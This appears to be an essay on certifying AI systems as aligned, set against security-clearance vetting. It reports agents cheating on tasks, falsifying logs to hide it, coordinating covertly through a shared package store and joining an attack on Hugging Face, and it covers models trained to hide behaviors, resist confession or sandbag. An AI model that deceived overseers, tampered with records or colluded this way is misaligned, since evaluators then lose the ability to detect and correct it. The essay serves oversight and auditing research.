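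Suppose a checking program catches 90 percent of a model's crude false claims but only 20 percent of its subtle ones. If the developer rewards every claim that passes and penalizes every claim the program catches, crude false claims are rewarded 10 percent of the time and subtle ones 80 percent. Training on these results could teach the model to lie in ways that are harder to catch, rather than to be honest.

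The Hugging Face agents responded similarly to an expected penalty. They had been told that they would fail if they used anything but the specified weakness. Many had already worked out their flag by another method, and they described themselves as "poisoned" because they assumed the scorer would find the evidence and fail them. They kept cheating and looked for ways to erase or falsify the evidence. METR's team examined about 1,300 transcripts. In at least 20 percent, agents showed clear interest in tampering with the record, and in about 7 percent, an agent successfully falsified commands. All the falsified commands the team found were small trials.

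An experiment shows more directly how penalties can remove confessions without removing the conduct. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave AI models hidden behaviors, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, then trained the models not to admit to them. Models confessed least when this training explicitly penalized confessions, but all of them still showed the hidden behavior more strongly than the original model. A developer could penalize confessions by accident if it trained a model on a score that fell whenever the model admitted a fault.

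A certifier can still deter the people involved from lying. An executive who must sign the developer's submission risks a penalty for a false statement, and the certifier can revoke the certificate. For the system itself, rewarding honesty may work better than punishing lies. Guideline E gives an applicant credit for promptly correcting a falsehood, and a developer could similarly reward an agent for reporting that its task is impossible.

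### Mistakes that spread to every copy

If an agency wrongly clears an engineer, the damage is mostly limited to what she can reach. Her colleagues have their own characters, and the agency investigated each of them separately. But copies of an AI model share whatever flaws the model has.

Among 1,000 employees who each have a 0.1 percent chance of being untrustworthy, the expected number of bad actors is one. It is also one among 1,000 copies of a model that has a 0.1 percent chance of a serious flaw. If the employees are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is untrustworthy, but almost no chance that ten are. With the copies, there is a 99.9 percent chance that none has the flaw and a 0.1 percent chance that all 1,000 do. Organizations that handle secrets can survive one traitor, but a thousand at once could overwhelm the colleagues and monitors who might have stopped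 one.

The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case so far of many agents failing together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some noticed that they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main resulting message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it, over 90 percent joined in.

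One agent's decisions could also affect many others. A coordinator agent sent an estimated 10 percent of all work assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced to it.

Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board, so these numbers don't prove that every copy of the model was dangerous. The agents that did use it had usually received an impossible task, and an estimated 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym tasks are impossible. The flaw seems to have done little harm without both a frustrating task and a way to communicate. A certifier who had tested one agent at a time on solvable tasks could easily have missed it. More than one model had the flaw, since about 5 percent of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

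Shared flaws can also affect the investigation. An agency wouldn't have one member of a spy ring review the files on the others, but an AI system may be investigated using a model with the same flaws. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol made mistakes that the team took some time to notice. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent using stolen credentials had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR found no sign that Sol had lied, but couldn't rule it out.

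A certifier can reduce this risk by testing agents in groups as well as alone, limiting how many copies run and how they communicate, and using people or an unrelated model as monitors. Shared flaws are also easier to repair, because a developer who finds a fix that works can apply it to every copy, while an agency that learns why one clerk sold secrets still has to investigate the other clerks one by one.

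### Who the evaluators depend on

Unlike the engineer's employer, AI developers still make the decision themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged the problem, writing that even in reports of hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment during and after training. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

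In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluations, although it says pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture, Anthropic's first choice, was already a commercial partner, and the two companies had a joint business group. Accenture would therefore not meet the standard that a group of evaluators proposed in an open letter, which said embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

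Control over publication is also in dispute. Unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that its previous evaluators control their own conclusions, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

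Ten days later, Anthropic gave METR much better terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal tools, and can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories such as customer data, and METR can object publicly if it thinks they go too far. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the team doesn't automatically see details of how the models are built, because METR staff may also work with other developers.

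So far METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Under Anthropic's three-tier system, evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish freely, and those in the lowest tier need the company's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

OpenAI was further behind in October, still finalizing contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI had also just fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. If they are right, other employees will have good reason to keep quiet, and access to the building will be much less useful.

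By December, thezvi had concluded in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company was providing the full employee-like access it had promised, largely because of concerns about intellectual property. The team's size is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", noting that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

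A DOHA judge doesn't need the Defense Department's goodwill to be assigned the next case, but an outside evaluator of AI systems can depend on a developer's goodwill even without being paid. METR took no money from OpenAI for its work on the Hugging Face attack, though it used an estimated $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. OpenAI set the limits of the investigation and could redact non-public information. METR admits that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

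Even at Anthropic, the evaluators assess and publish but don't decide whether to release a model. The assumption that the adjudicator is independent of the sponsor therefore doesn't hold yet. It should be the easiest of the six assumptions to satisfy, because it concerns institutions rather than anything peculiar to AI. A law could give a public body the power to choose the evaluators, collect fees from developers to pay them, and grant or refuse certificates. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators, so developers at least couldn't withdraw the evaluators' access.

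### Better evidence than a clearance file

Certifiers also have some advantages over adjudicators. An investigator can ask the engineer about her debts only once or twice before her answers become rehearsed, but a certifier can give a model the same task 2,000 times, each time from a fresh start, and measure how often a behavior occurs instead of guessing from a single incident. The certifier can also change one detail of the task to see whether it affects the model's behavior.

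A developer's logs can also be far more complete than a clearance file, though in practice they may have gaps. METR's team estimated that it had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' message board activity. Most transcripts were missing small parts, partly because the agents' software environments had reset, and some contained the falsified commands. A log is good evidence only if the agent can't alter it, so developers should keep logs on systems the agent can't reach.

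Researchers can also examine part of what happens inside a model. Sheshadri and colleagues tested a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. One of their models had a hidden bias against regulating AI. An AI investigator identified the bias in 1 of 16 attempts through ordinary questioning, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see these patterns. Some of the patterns concerned AI governance and regulation.

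Other tools did harm. One altered the model's internal activity to push it toward honesty, but the model then often admitted to faults it didn't have, which wasted investigators' time. A certifier should therefore treat readings of a model's internal activity as cautiously as polygraph charts, using them to decide where to look and confirming what they suggest in some other way.

### Testing auditors on known flaws

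Clearance researchers can't count the spies that vetting misses, but AI researchers can test an audit by giving auditors models with deliberately hidden flaws and counting how many the auditors find.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. The team that didn't could only converse with the model, without access to its internal workings or training data.

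Human teams can't play such a game twice with the same model, because the second time they already know the answer. So Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which started fresh each time. From one base model they made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, using two methods of planting each behavior and two methods of training the model not to confess. The investigator tried each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each attempt, it questioned the model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

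| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hold ordinary conversations only | 35.5% |
| Also have the model continue many varied pieces of raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Also have the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Also choose the first words of the model's replies, in many variations | 51.6% |
| Also read reports from an automated audit with its standard scenarios | 30.9% |
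| Also push the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all tools, it averaged 51 percent on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. It averaged 22 percent on the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behavior and had stronger training against confessing, and no tool helped much with that group.

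Suppose a certifier thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and her audit finds nothing. If the audit catches 58 percent of such flaws and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to about 2.2 percent. If it catches 22 percent, the chance falls only to about 3.9 percent. A developer could truthfully report a clean audit in both cases, but the second would be nearly worthless. Certifiers should therefore publish their auditors' success rates next to the results.

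They also need to know how often auditors raise false alarms, because an auditor that flagged every model would never miss a flaw, but its warnings would be useless. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the investigator had no sound models to clear. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor, Sid Black and colleagues set a task closer to certification. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability in certain conditions, and another team tried to tell these from the honest ones. The second team couldn't do so reliably, and questioning the models from outside was not enough.

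### From planted flaws to natural ones

The results for planted flaws may not apply to flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training. Brief training on one behavior tends to leave traces easy to find in a model's internal activity. Flaws that develop gradually over long training may be more diffuse and harder to detect. Researchers also plant only the flaws they can think of, and few would have thought of agents sacrificing their own scores to help other agents cheat.

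Natural flaws may be easier to find in some cases. Researchers deliberately trained the AuditBench models to resist questioning, while a natural flaw may come without such training. Developers can also use much stronger investigators than Haiku 4.5 and give them more time. Because nobody knows which of these differences matters most, Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing auditors on many kinds of models. They warn that a benchmark built on only one kind could create "false confidence".

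Developers could narrow this gap by keeping models that went wrong without anyone intending it. HPIM would be especially valuable because OpenAI had apparently not built it to demonstrate bad behavior, and METR's report documents what it did. Auditors who hadn't read the report could examine the model in a secure environment, and researchers could check whether the auditors predicted anything like the attack. If auditors who did well on planted flaws also did well on models like this one, their scores on planted flaws would be much stronger evidence that they can find unintended ones.

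A certification body could test its own staff by mixing both kinds of model, along with sound ones, into the real applications without telling the certifiers which were which. This would measure how often certifiers approve a flawed model and how often they refuse a sound one. The clearance system can't measure either rate, because no agency can create an applicant whose future loyalty it knows. The scores would measure auditing skill, not alignment itself, but they would give the body something to check judgments against.

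### False confidence

A certificate might do more harm than good until such tests exist. Once a model is certified, customers may stop doing their own checks, the developer may give it more access, and legislators may think they have dealt with the problem. Krell described a similar danger in security audits, where two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". An evaluator who has spent months inside the company may make the assurance even more convincing.

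The extra harm could outweigh the benefit of better decisions. Suppose certification leads developers to release 30 percent fewer flawed models, but customers trust certified models so much that each flawed one does twice the damage. Total harm would then rise by 40 percent. With the same drop in flawed models, certification would reduce total harm only if the damage from each one grew by less than about 43 percent. Nobody has measured either effect for AI systems.

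Defenders of certification can reply that without it, developers would keep releasing models on their own judgment, with the same weak evidence and less structure. Customers may also trust a developer's own rating more than they should.

This reply is a good argument for structured, independent judgment, but a weaker one for calling the result a certificate of alignment. A public body could keep most of the benefit by requiring the common list of concerns, the independent evaluators and the written reasons, without calling the model "aligned", which is the word most likely to mislead people.

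If a law or a customer needs a yes-or-no answer, the certifier can give one for a single version of a system and a single use, as with the coding agent. She can also state what share of planted flaws her auditors found in their last test, for example 58 percent. Some customers would ignore the figure, but an insurer or a regulator could use it to decide what other safeguards to require.
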